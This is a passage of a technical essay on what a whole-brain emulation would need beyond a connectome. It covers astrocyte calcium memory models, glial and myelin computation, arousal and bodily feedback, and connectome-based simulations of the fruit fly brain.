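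τ<sub>s</sub> ds<sub>ij</sub>/dt = −αs<sub>ij</sub> + f(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>, p<sub>ij</sub>) + c<sub>ij</sub>

It depends on the two neurons and on p<sub>ij</sub>, the calcium in the branch around that synapse. The calcium follows

τ<sub>p</sub> dp<sub>ij</sub>/dt = −γp<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>kl</sub> T<sub>ijkl</sub> ψ(p<sub>kl</sub>) + κ(s<sub>ij</sub>) + d<sub>ij</sub>

The function κ is the synapse's effect on the branch, and d<sub>ij</sub> could represent a neuromodulator such as noradrenaline. T<sub>ijkl</sub> is how strongly calcium in the branch around one synapse (between *k* and *l*) affects the branch around another (between *i* and *j*). In this model, the values of T store the memories.

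To see what the astrocyte adds, Kozachkov and colleagues chose a simple version in which f is φ<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>j</sub> + ψ<sub>ij</sub> and κ is the synaptic strength g<sub>ij</sub>. (Here φ<sub>i</sub> is short for φ(x<sub>i</sub>), and similarly for the others.) They ignored the leaks and constant inputs and asked where the synapses and calcium would settle. The synapse stops changing when ψ<sub>ij</sub> = −φ<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>j</sub>. Putting this into the calcium equation gives

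g<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>kl</sub> T<sub>ijkl</sub> φ<sub>k</sub>φ<sub>l</sub>

So the strength of the synapse between two neurons depends on the activity of other pairs of neurons. If T<sub>1234</sub> is 0.5 and neurons 3 and 4 fire at rates of 2 and 3, they add 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to the strength of the synapse between neurons 1 and 2. If neuron 4 falls silent, they add nothing. Substituting this strength into the first equation, with λ set to 1, leaves an equation with only neurons in it:

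τ<sub>n</sub> dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = −x<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>jkl</sub> T<sub>ijkl</sub> φ<sub>j</sub>φ<sub>k</sub>φ<sub>l</sub>

An ordinary synapse connects two neurons. Here each term involves four, as if the astrocyte had created synapses with four ends.

Earlier work had shown that a network of N neurons with four-way connections can store a number of memories proportional to N<sup>3</sup>. The model has N neurons, about N<sup>2</sup> synapses and as many astrocyte branches, so the number of computing units grows as N<sup>2</sup> and the number of memories per unit grows in proportion to N. In an earlier biological version of such a network, which used extra neurons instead of an astrocyte, the number of memories per unit stayed the same at every size.

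The advantage looks smaller per adjustable parameter. A memory of N independent bits needs about N parameters, so N<sup>3</sup> memories need about N<sup>4</sup>, the number of values in T. The astrocyte therefore stores roughly one bit per parameter, about as much as a synapse does in an ordinary network. The astrocyte stores more per unit because the unit count includes its branches but not the connections between them.

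The model would need a huge number of those connections. An astrocyte that surrounds a million synapses would correspond to a network of 1,000 neurons in the model. Each of its million branches would need a separately adjusted link to every other branch, for a total of 10<sup>12</sup> links inside one cell. The whole brain has only 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses. Calcium spreads most easily between neighbouring branches, and nobody has found anything like a separate, adjustable channel between every pair.

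Kozachkov and colleagues recognise this problem and calculate that with fewer links, where each branch connects to *r* others, the network can store about rN memories. If *r* stays constant as the network grows, the number of memories grows only in proportion to N, as in an ordinary network without an astrocyte. The extra capacity therefore depends on the number of links per branch, which researchers could in principle measure.

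The proof that the network always settles into a stable state also assumes symmetry. The effect of one branch on another must equal the effect in the opposite direction, which is plausible if calcium simply diffuses between them. But the synapse from neuron *i* to neuron *j* must also be as strong as the one from *j* to *i*, which is generally not true of real synapses. To see whether this mattered, Kozachkov and colleagues trained a version without the symmetry, and it successfully filled in pictures with about 40 per cent of the pixels missing. This shows that the network can work without symmetry, but not that it keeps the same capacity. They trained it with a standard machine-learning method that may have no equivalent in brains.

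The version with symmetry stored 25 pictures, and the paper shows the network recovering four of them. This confirms the storage rule works, but it does not test how capacity grows with N.

The derivation also assumes that the synapses and astrocyte settle before the neurons change, whereas in a brain the neurons are faster. This doesn't affect which patterns the network can store, because the speeds drop out of the equations once everything has settled. But it does affect how long recall takes. If calcium needs several seconds to settle, recall also takes several seconds, while people can often recognise a face in well under a second.

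Nobody has direct evidence that calcium flows inside astrocytes store memories. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest testing this by stopping calcium from diffusing within astrocytes, which should badly impair recall if the idea is right. Mice without IP3R2 learn normally, which counts somewhat against the idea, although the model could use a different molecule. If the model were right, a perfect copy of every neuron and synapse would still lack many of a person's memories. The model is better evidence that astrocytes could store memories than that they do.

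### How much computation glia would add

Calcium signals in glia are slow enough that a model could update them much less often than neurons. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* cites a 1998 experiment in which calcium waves crossed a rat's retina at about 14 micrometres a second, and notes that spikes travel about a million times faster. It concludes that glia may add a small factor to the brain's signalling capacity but are unlikely to change its nature.

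Even at this slow speed, a model could need a lot of computation if it tracks many quantities. The table gives rough figures for a human brain if a model updates each quantity ten times a second. The figures are based on ten operations per update in the first two rows and one per link in the last.

| What the model tracks | Number of quantities | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| One calcium level for each glial cell | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
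| One calcium level beside each synapse | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| The same, with each level linked to a million others | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> |

One variable per glial cell would hardly change Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, and it might be enough for the slow effects of noradrenaline. A variable at each synapse would take more computation than the rest of the model, unless the modeller updated these variables less often. Linking all the branches, as in the memory model, would take at least a million times Carlsmith's figure. Glia would therefore add little computation if they mainly regulate groups of synapses, but a very large amount if their internal connections store memories in detail.

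### Myelin and microglia

Oligodendrocytes make myelin, which helps to determine when spikes arrive. A spike moving at 2 metres a second takes 50 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. If extra myelin makes it 10 per cent faster, it arrives about 4.5 milliseconds earlier.

A difference of a few milliseconds in when inputs arrive can determine whether a neuron fires. Suppose a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, and two inputs each raise its voltage by 8 millivolts. If they arrive together, the voltage reaches 16 millivolts above rest and the neuron fires. If one arrives 4.5 milliseconds early, its effect has faded to 6.4 millivolts when the other arrives, so the total is 14.4 and the neuron does not fire. Changes in timing can also affect learning at synapses sensitive to the order of spikes.

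Myelin changes with experience, but slowly. In 2014 Ian McKenzie and colleagues stopped adult mice from making new oligodendrocytes, the cells that produce myelin, and found that the mice were worse at learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Mice that had learned to use the wheel before this intervention could still run on it normally. In 2020 Simon Pan and colleagues found that mice that couldn't form new myelin remembered a frightening place soon after training but did worse when tested weeks later.

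For a short run, a modeller can estimate each axon's delay from the same scans that provide the connectome, because electron microscope images show how thick the axon and its sheath are. A model that has to learn new skills or keep memories for weeks may need to update these delays. That would take very little computing power, because myelin changes over hours or days. The rule for how activity changes myelin is much less certain. In a follow-up study in 2016, mice that couldn't make new oligodendrocytes fell behind within hours of first trying the wheel, perhaps too soon for finished myelin to explain the difference. The new cells may also help in some other way.

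Microglia clear away dead cells and can remove synapses. Researchers disagree about how much an adult brain needs them from day to day. In 2013 Christopher Parkhurst and colleagues removed most of them from mice and found that the mice formed fewer new synapses during learning and did worse on several tasks. A year later Monica Elmore and colleagues used a drug to remove nearly all of them from adult mice and found no clear problems with behaviour or learning. An emulation probably doesn't need to model microglia as cells, since it has no infections or dead neurons. But if microglia help determine which synapses are lost, a model that runs for months would need a rule that removes the same synapses.

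## Arousal, autonomic regulation and signals from the body

Much of the noradrenaline that acts on astrocytes comes from a small group of cells in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. The brainstem also controls breathing and blood pressure, and it receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. Arousal systems keep the cortex awake, the autonomic nervous system adjusts the heart, blood vessels, gut and other organs without conscious effort, and interoceptive signals carry information about those organs back to the brain. People who say that a mind needs a body often fail to distinguish these three functions. An emulation has no heart to regulate, but it still has to be awake, and some of its behaviour may depend on the signals that a heart would normally send.

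### How the brain keeps the cortex awake

Encephalitis lethargica, the illness that Sacks's patients had survived, made many people sleep for most of the day. According to *Neurophysiology of Sleep and Wakefulness*, Constantin von Economo traced the illness to damage in the upper brainstem and the back of the hypothalamus, and proposed that a system rising from the brainstem keeps people awake. Nearly two decades later Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun confirmed this by stimulating the brainstem of anaesthetised cats. The slow waves in the cats' EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) changed to the fast, shallow pattern of a waking brain.

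The arousal system has two main branches. One goes to the thalamus, which passes most sensory signals on to the cortex. The other bypasses the thalamus and reaches the cortex through the hypothalamus and basal forebrain. Many of the system's cells release acetylcholine or monoamines, so a modeller might expect to wake a simulated cortex just by adding those chemicals.

Animal experiments suggest that arousal signals reach the cortex by several routes that can partly replace one another. Some of these routes use ordinary synapses, which a connectome would show if it covered the brainstem. *Neural Circuitry Underlying Waking Up to Hypercapnia* notes that destroying the acetylcholine and monoamine cells of the upper brainstem, separately or together, hardly changes how much time cats and rats spend awake. Large lesions of the nearby parabrachial nucleus, however, cause a deep coma. Many neurons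 there release glutamate, and animals sleep more when those neurons can't release it. Damage to the basal forebrain usually slows the EEG without causing a coma, although *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* found one report of rats that became comatose.

Brain injuries in people help to distinguish the brain regions that support arousal from those that keep the body alive. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, damage to the lower half of the brainstem, which contains the cells that drive breathing, does not usually cause a coma, so a patient may need a ventilator and still be conscious. Damage higher in the brainstem is more likely to impair consciousness. *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness* cites a study in which comatose patients had about 20 per cent fewer connections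 from the upper brainstem to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain.

Arousal isn't enough for consciousness either, as *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* points out. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness.

### Why a cortex without arousal signals produces slow waves

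In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between firing and silence about once a second, and the EEG shows large slow waves. Adaptation, the process that makes a neuron harder to excite as it fires, offers a simple explanation. Suppose a group of neurons excite one another. Let x be 1 when the group is firing and 0 when it is silent, let *a* be its adaptation, and let I be the arousal signal. The group fires whenever

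I + x − a > 0

and its adaptation follows

τ da/dt = −a + 1.5x

Suppose τ is 0.3 seconds and I is 0.1. Once the group starts firing, its neurons keep each other firing until *a* reaches 1.1, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The group then stays silent until *a* falls to 0.1, which takes another 0.7 seconds, and the cycle repeats. If I rises to 0.6, *a* would have to pass 1.6 to stop the firing, but it can never exceed 1.5, so the group fires continuously.

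The numbers in this example are invented, and real arousal signals also weaken adaptation itself. But the example shows how a single constant could move a network from a sleep-like rhythm to steady activity without changing its wiring. A constant might therefore be enough for a short run, but an emulation that ran for days on the same constant would never sleep or become more alert when something important happened.

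### A hemisphere cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere. In a hemispherotomy, they cut the hemisphere's links with the brainstem, thalamus, basal ganglia and opposite hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The children recover at least some of their abilities using the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex is still alive, but it can't move the body and receives no sensory signals, except from the nose in some patients.

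In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared EEG recordings from ten children before and after such surgery, which disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back and side of the brain in three. The children were awake during the recordings, and a neurologist removed any stretches that contained epileptic activity. The later recordings took place 7 to 35 months after the operation.

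The researchers mainly measured the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly EEG power falls as frequency rises. If the exponent is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if it is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent means that slow activity makes up more of the signal, as it does in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children, but on the connected side in only five. Compared with values from 44 healthy children, the exponent in the disconnected cortex fell between those for the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), while the connected side looked awake. Before the operation, the diseased cortex had been between waking and the lightest sleep, so disease alone doesn't explain the change.

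The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the opposite side, but its EEG did not slow significantly, which suggests that the missing input came from below the cortex. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* also suggests this, because it found that surgically cutting only the links between patients' hemispheres is not enough to make one hemisphere sleep on its own. But hemispherotomy removes arousal signals, the thalamus and sensory input at once, so Colombo and colleagues could not tell how much each one mattered.

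The isolated cortex was in a slightly different state from a normal sleeping brain. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus. The thalamus probably makes slow waves larger by helping distant areas of the cortex synchronize their activity.

An accurate emulation of the cortex alone would therefore probably produce slow waves rather than think. Researchers might blame crude neuron models or bad synapse data when the cause was actually the missing input. They could also use the slow waves as a test, since a good model of the cortex should produce them when isolated and stop when the missing signals are restored. Modellers who study a patch of cortex often give it a steady background input to represent the rest of the brain, and that input may partly substitute for an arousal system.

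Some evidence suggests that a replacement signal could help. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes cats that were comatose after researchers cut through the upper brainstem. Electrically stimulating the basal forebrain made their EEG look active again. However, a waking EEG doesn't establish that the mind is working, and the cats still had a thalamus.

### What the recordings leave open about experience

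An isolated hemisphere cannot report whether it feels anything. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children and found that activity in the isolated side resembled that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients found that the disconnected hemisphere kept its usual networks, including one active in daydreaming, and suggested it might be an "island of awareness". But similar networks can persist in comas and under general anaesthesia, so their survival is weak evidence of experience.

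Colombo and colleagues think their results provisionally support absent or reduced awareness. Slow waves come with silent periods that interrupt the exchange of signals between cortical areas, and according to many theories, consciousness needs that exchange. People woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience at all after 22 to 50 per cent of awakenings, and after about 70 per cent in a survey of the deepest stage.

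Even so, people report some kind of dream after many awakenings. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also be awake and conscious while their EEG shows strong slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp may miss small areas that are more awake than their surroundings. A better test would be to stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complicated its response is. This method can detect consciousness even in brains with strong slow waves, but it relies on patterns found in people who could report their experiences, and an isolated hemisphere may not follow them.

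### Patients whose organs no longer respond

An awake brain also sends commands to the organs, which send back signals about their responses. In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people need this feedback to make good decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, a bad outcome produces a bodily response, such as a racing heart or sweating. When the person later considers a similar choice, part of that response returns and steers them away from it, often before they can explain why.

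Much of the evidence came from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional large penalties leave players down an average of $250 over every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but leave players up $250 over every ten. Healthy players gradually move to the safer decks, and their palms begin to sweat before they reach for a risky one. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobe tend to keep choosing the risky decks and don't show this warning response.

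But those patients have damaged brains, so their poor choices may not result from missing signals from the body. People with pure autonomic failure provide a better test because their brains are largely spared. They gradually lose the nerves that control their organs, usually from middle age, so their hearts no longer speed up and their skin no longer sweats normally under stress.

In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), Heims and colleagues found that these patients did as well as healthy people at the gambling task. They should have done badly if decisions depended on bodily responses as they happen. The patients also performed normally at recognising emotions in faces, working out what other people were thinking and judging social situations. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, and the researchers said this result needed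 confirming.

The loss does affect the brain. In *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001), Critchley and colleagues compared brain scans of such patients and healthy people. Activity in the upper back of the pons, part of the brainstem, differed between the groups whatever the task, while differences in parts of the cingulate and parietal cortex depended on the task. The researchers also reported subtle changes in the patients' emotional responses. Still, most of the abilities that Heims and colleagues tested don't depend on the missing feedback.

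Damasio's theory can accommodate this. It includes an "as if" loop, in which the brain produces the pattern a bodily response would have caused, without involving the body. The patients had about fifty years of normal responses to learn such patterns from. The loop makes the theory harder to test, but it would make emulation easier, because a copy of an adult brain would include whatever patterns the person had already learned.

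Pure autonomic failure mainly damages the nerves going out to the organs, so the brain still receives signals from a beating heart, though one that hardly reacts to events. The patients are therefore better evidence that a model can hold these signals constant than that it can omit them. They also lost their responses over years, which gave their brains time to adjust.

Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006) found in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure* that some patients had trouble thinking, most commonly with speed, attention and planning. They suspected that low blood pressure left the patients' brains short of blood, though missing bodily arousal might also have contributed. *Potential Interactions between the Autonomic Nervous System and Higher Level Functions* supports the blood-supply explanation, because such patients think less well when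 their blood pressure suddenly falls. If that is the main cause, the autonomic system's role here is mainly to keep the brain supplied with blood.

### A faster heart and a more cautious mouse

The patients show how much can survive without normal feedback, but not whether that feedback has any effect. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing the heartbeat directly. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive channel into the heart muscle of mice, then fitted each mouse with a vest containing a small lamp. Flashes through the skin made the heart beat at 900 beats a minute for half a second, followed by 1.5 seconds of rest. Control mice received the same light but lacked the channel.

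The mice didn't seem to find a racing heart unpleasant in itself. In a two-sided box, they spent as much time on the side where the lamp made their hearts race as on the other side. But in a raised maze with two open arms, the 16 mice with racing hearts spent less time in the exposed areas than the 16 controls did.

In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever up to 50 times for water. The faster heartbeat made no difference when pressing was safe. When one press in ten gave a mild shock instead, the eight control mice kept pressing at about the same rate, while the eight with faster heartbeats slowed down and three of them stopped before the end. Control mice slowed only when the risk of a shock rose to 30 per cent.

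The effect depended on the posterior insula, a part of the cortex that receives signals from the organs. Among mice with racing hearts, all six completed the task when the researchers suppressed this area, compared with one of six when they did not. Suppressing part of the prefrontal cortex made no clear difference.

Pacing a heart with light also changes how it pumps, so the mice may have reacted to something other than the faster rate. Hsueh and colleagues found no effect when they paced hearts irregularly at around 660 beats a minute, close to the normal rate, so the faster rate is a more likely cause than the artificial rhythm. If the rate is the cause, a model of a frightened mouse needs heart rate as a state variable and must combine it with information about danger, because a racing heart changed behaviour only in risky places.

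### Neurons that respond to the pulse

Signals from the heart usually reach the cortex through nerves and several relays. Salameh, Bitzenhofer and colleagues (2024), in *Blood pressure pulsations modulate central neuronal activity via mechanosensitive ion channels*, found what seems to be a shorter route. They kept a rat's brain and nose alive outside the body by pumping artificial blood through the vessels. In the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, the voltage rose and fell in time with the pump.

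The Transmitter's *Neurons in rat olfactory bulb ‘feel the pulse’* reports that the signal disappeared when the fluid contained no oxygen, so living cells must have produced it, not an electrical fault or movement of the tissue. It also disappeared when the researchers applied a tarantula venom toxin that blocks pressure-sensitive channels. The neurons apparently detect the stretching caused by each pulse of blood, without needing a synapse.

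In awake mice, about 15 per cent of the recorded neurons in the olfactory bulb fired in time with the heartbeat, responding within about 20 milliseconds. *Brain Regulates Neuronal Activity Directly through the Heartbeat* (Wang, Zhang and Ren, 2024) notes that this effect was much weaker than that of breathing. *Blood pressure pulsations modulate olfactory bulb activity via mechanosensitive ion channels* (Jammal Salameh, 2024) reports that some neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex also followed the heartbeat.

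The physiologist Igor Felippe told The Transmitter that the pulsing brain might bump against the electrode, and that neurons could be responding to that contact. Recording with light instead of electrodes would help settle this. Even if the effect is real, nobody knows what it does for the animal.

A connectome would leave out the signal from the pulse, but it would be easy to add as a small regular input to the right neurons. Ordinary thinking probably doesn't depend on the signal's exact timing. A person's heart rate can double on a flight of stairs, so evolution would have selected against brains that worked at only one heart rate. The brain could still use the pulse as information about the body.

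### Loops between the fly's nerves and its organs

Each of these experiments examined one organ. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped such connections across most of a female fruit fly's nervous system. The map covers about 160,000 neurons in the brain and the nerve cord, which corresponds to a spinal cord, and 155 people spent roughly three and a half years correcting it. The researchers also worked out which muscles, sense organs, glands and internal organs many of the neurons serve.

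To estimate how strongly one neuron could influence another, the researchers calculated how a steady signal would spread through the network. They weighted each connection by its share of the receiving cell's synapses. If neuron A supplies 20 per cent of B's inputs and B supplies 50 per cent of C's, A's influence on C by that route is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. The full calculation adds up the influence from every route.

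The analysis covered about 1,000 neurons that control muscles, hormone-releasing cells or internal organs. For most groups of these neurons, the strongest influence came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. For example, the neurons that move the throat respond mainly to sensors in the throat. Swallowing stimulates those sensors, so the loop from neurons to muscle and back passes through the body.

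Longer connections link these local loops. Cells that appear to sense oxygen in the abdomen connect, through one type of ascending neuron, to brain cells that release insulin-like hormones. One descending neuron connects both to the motor neurons that power the wings and to cells whose hormone releases stored energy. The same neuron receives input from neurons sensitive to thirst, perhaps because hard flying uses up water. A separate loop runs from sensors in the uterus to the brain and back to the uterine muscles.

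The areas most involved in learning and navigation had relatively little influence on the neurons that control the body. Bates and colleagues suggest that these areas supervise some actions while local loops handle most routine control. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that earlier maps had been like "a brain in a vat" (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*).

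These results all come from anatomy. The calculation ignores whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and only 18 per cent of the detected synapses had identified cells on both sides. The worm's connectome predicted measured signals poorly, so some of the fly's loops may also be weaker than they look. The results also do not show that human thought has the same arrangement. But they are a good reason to expect a fly brain without a body to behave abnormally, because losing the body would break many of its strongest control loops.

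### What a simulated body would have to provide

A modeller can repair a broken loop without simulating every organ in detail. The table lists what each function does for a living animal separately from what an emulation would probably need.

| Function | In a living animal | In an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Blood flow to the brain | Brings oxygen and fuel | Nothing, apart from any signal in the pulse |
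| Control of breathing and blood pressure | Keeps the organs working | Nothing for survival |
| Arousal | Switches between sleep and waking | A signal that changes with time and events |
| Feedback from the heart | Shows how hard the body is working | A heart rate that responds to the brain |
| Hunger and thirst | Make the animal eat and drink | A few slow variables, to keep the same motives |
| Feedback from muscles and skin | Guides movement | A body, real or simulated, that moves |

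The heart rate has to respond to the brain because fear speeds up the heart and a faster heart can increase fear. Suppose fear F depends on the threat T and on the rise in heart rate H, and that H depends on F:

F = T + 0.5H

H = 0.6F

Combining the two gives F = T/0.7, or about 1.43 times the threat. If the modeller fixes H at zero, fear equals T, which is 30 per cent lower. Fear still rises with the threat, so many of the model's decisions might be the same, but its emotions are weaker. Calculating H from the second equation would fix this and take almost no computing power. Playing back a recording of a real heart wouldn't, because the recording wouldn't respond to F.

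The numbers are made up, and finding the right equation for a particular person would require measurements. Movement needs a much more detailed stand-in for the body, since every step changes the signals from many muscles, joints and patches of skin. For this reason, researchers have begun to connect fly brain models to simulated bodies.

Some philosophers think the body does more than supply a few input signals. In *Biological Cognition*, Huebner and Schulkin argue that remembering and planning developed to help animals meet their physical and social needs. Elephants, for instance, remember the way to a salt mine for years and change the timing of their visits when poachers threaten them. On this view, a model of elephant memory that left out the need for salt would miss much of what determines which memories matter and when the animal uses them.

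This is a good argument for including needs in an emulation, but it doesn't show that the needs have to be real. Huebner and Schulkin themselves define mental processes by their causal roles in thought, behaviour and experience. If a variable rises as simulated salt runs low and makes the model search for more, it could play much the same causal role as a real shortage. Whether consciousness requires a living body is a separate question.

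An emulated adult brain might manage with a crude simulated body, as patients with autonomic failure manage with organs that barely respond. An emulated infant brain would have no learned responses, and these patients provide little evidence about how it would develop.

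## Fly brains simulated with identical simple neurons

Most fly brain models connected to simulated bodies leave out dendrites, adaptive thresholds, slow neuromodulation and glial functions. Their neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) units that all follow the same equation with the same constants. They differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells. If such a model behaves like a fly, the wiring must account for much of the behaviour. Where the model fails, researchers can look for details missing from the wiring diagram.

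### A brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the model that most of the others start from. It contains 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron has a voltage v, measured from rest, and a variable g for the input its synapses have recently received:

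τ<sub>m</sub> dv/dt = −v + g

τ<sub>s</sub> dg/dt = −g

Here τ<sub>m</sub> is 20 milliseconds and τ<sub>s</sub> is 5. The neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts, then resets and pauses for 2.2 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. g rises if the sending neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory.

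Shiu and colleagues took nearly all these numbers from earlier recordings and models. They adjusted only the 0.275 millivolts, choosing it so that a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly eats.

Under these equations, a connection needs about 160 synapses for one spike to make a resting neuron fire. v peaks about 9 milliseconds after a single spike, at roughly 16 per cent of the jump in g, so ten synapses raise the voltage by only 0.43 millivolts. Most connections have far fewer synapses than that 160, so a signal usually spreads only if several inputs arrive close together.

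Software predicted each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. The model treats GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and all other transmitters, including dopamine and serotonin, as excitatory. A neuromodulator therefore acts as a brief excitatory signal, with none of its slower effects on gain or learning.

### Predictions about feeding and grooming

The researchers compared 164 predictions from the model with experiments on living flies, in which they could activate or silence particular neurons with light. Some predictions were about which neurons respond to sugar or water, which make a fly extend its proboscis, and which it needs to feed normally. Others were about how tastes combine or the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Of all these predictions, 91 per cent were correct.

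The largest set of predictions came from a screen of 106 types of neuron in the main feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of them made real flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting no effect would have been right about 87 per cent, because most types had no effect. Outside the screen, 84 per cent of the model's predictions were correct.

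The model predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, the Ir94e neurons, would suppress feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low levels of salt. It also predicted that strong sugar would overcome this suppression but not the suppression caused by bitter tastes. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make similar numbers of synapses with the same cell (103 and 78), but the model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings confirmed this. Counting only the direct synapses would not have revealed the difference, because the second group also seems to activate neurons that inhibit the cell.

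The results depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled them. The exact strength of a synapse mattered much less. The model was still at least 85 per cent accurate when the researchers raised or lowered the 0.275 millivolts by 30 per cent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate. But when they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

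Two of the model's errors point to missing biology. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so activating it probably frees the feeding circuit from inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to remove. Flies also need a neuron called Usnea to feed, but it had no role in the model. Silencing Usnea had the same effect as disabling, in Usnea alone, a gene that cells use to make neuropeptides, so Usnea probably signals with a neuropeptide that the model leaves out.

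These tests covered a small part of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal made only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire. Shiu and colleagues say the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so its successes are mostly in predicting whether a neuron affects a response and in which direction.

### Giving each cell type its own properties

Vision is harder to simulate with identical neurons because detecting motion requires comparing signals that arrive at different times. Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, fed still images of bars into the same kind of LIF model. Many of its neurons responded best to bars at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons tended to prefer similar angles. But most of the T4 and T5 cells, which detect motion in a real fly, hardly fired. Liew and colleagues suggest that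 the still images were too weak a stimulus for these cells, so the test can't show whether using identical neurons also contributed.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 45,669 cells of 64 types, with connections from the connectome, and let the neurons differ by type. Each cell type had its own time constant and resting voltage, and each pair of connected types had its own strength per synapse. Many cells in the visual system don't spike, so the model used smoothly changing voltages instead of spikes. It had 734 unknown parameters, compared with more than a million if the connectome had not been used.

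The team found values for them by training the network to estimate motion in video sequences, using standard deep-learning methods and no recordings from neurons. They repeated this 50 times and compared the ten best networks with the results of 26 earlier studies. Taken together, these networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or dimming light. They also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones.

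To test whether training mattered, the researchers gave other networks the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers. These networks still correctly predicted most of the preferences for bright or dark, but they predicted poorly which cells detect the direction of motion. Training networks in which all excitatory cells shared one set of properties, and all inhibitory cells another, worked no better than using random values. This is good evidence that some functions follow from wiring and signs alone, while others need neurons with different properties.

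A network could do the task well without working like a fly's brain. In the best group of networks, one type of T4 cell responded to upward motion, as it does in the fly. In another group it responded to downward motion, although the average task error was almost the same (5.32, compared with 5.30 in the best group). Anyone fitting an emulation this way would need at least a few recordings to choose between such solutions. Recording from one cell type can also help to show how others respond, because the networks with correct T4 responses also had correct responses in two of the cell types that feed into T4 cells.

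### Fifteen pathways in an untuned network

Fitting makes a model more accurate but harder to interpret, because training can compensate for errors in the wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, therefore kept every constant at the value Shiu and colleagues had used. They applied the model to Bates and colleagues' map of another fly's brain and nerve cord. The network has 172,433 units and 35.7 million synapses. The units include 6,281 glia, which the model treats as neurons, but these and other non-neuronal cells make only 0.07 per cent of the output synapses.

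Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known. They wrote down the criteria for success in advance. A pathway passed only if it met these criteria with the original wiring and failed them in a rewired network, where each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had random partners.

| Neurons activated | Role in a real fly | Result in the model |
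|---|---|---|
| Sugar sensors on the mouthparts | Extend the proboscis | Passed |
| Bitter sensors | Suppress feeding | Passed |
| LPLC2 (detects approaching objects) | Escape | Passed |
| LC4 and LPLC2 together | Escape | Passed |
| DNg12 | Groom with the front legs | Passed |
| DNa02 | Turn | Passed, but would turn the simulated body the wrong way |
| PFL3 | Turn | Passed, with the same problem |
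| Giant fibre | Jump into flight | Worked only with an added electrical link |
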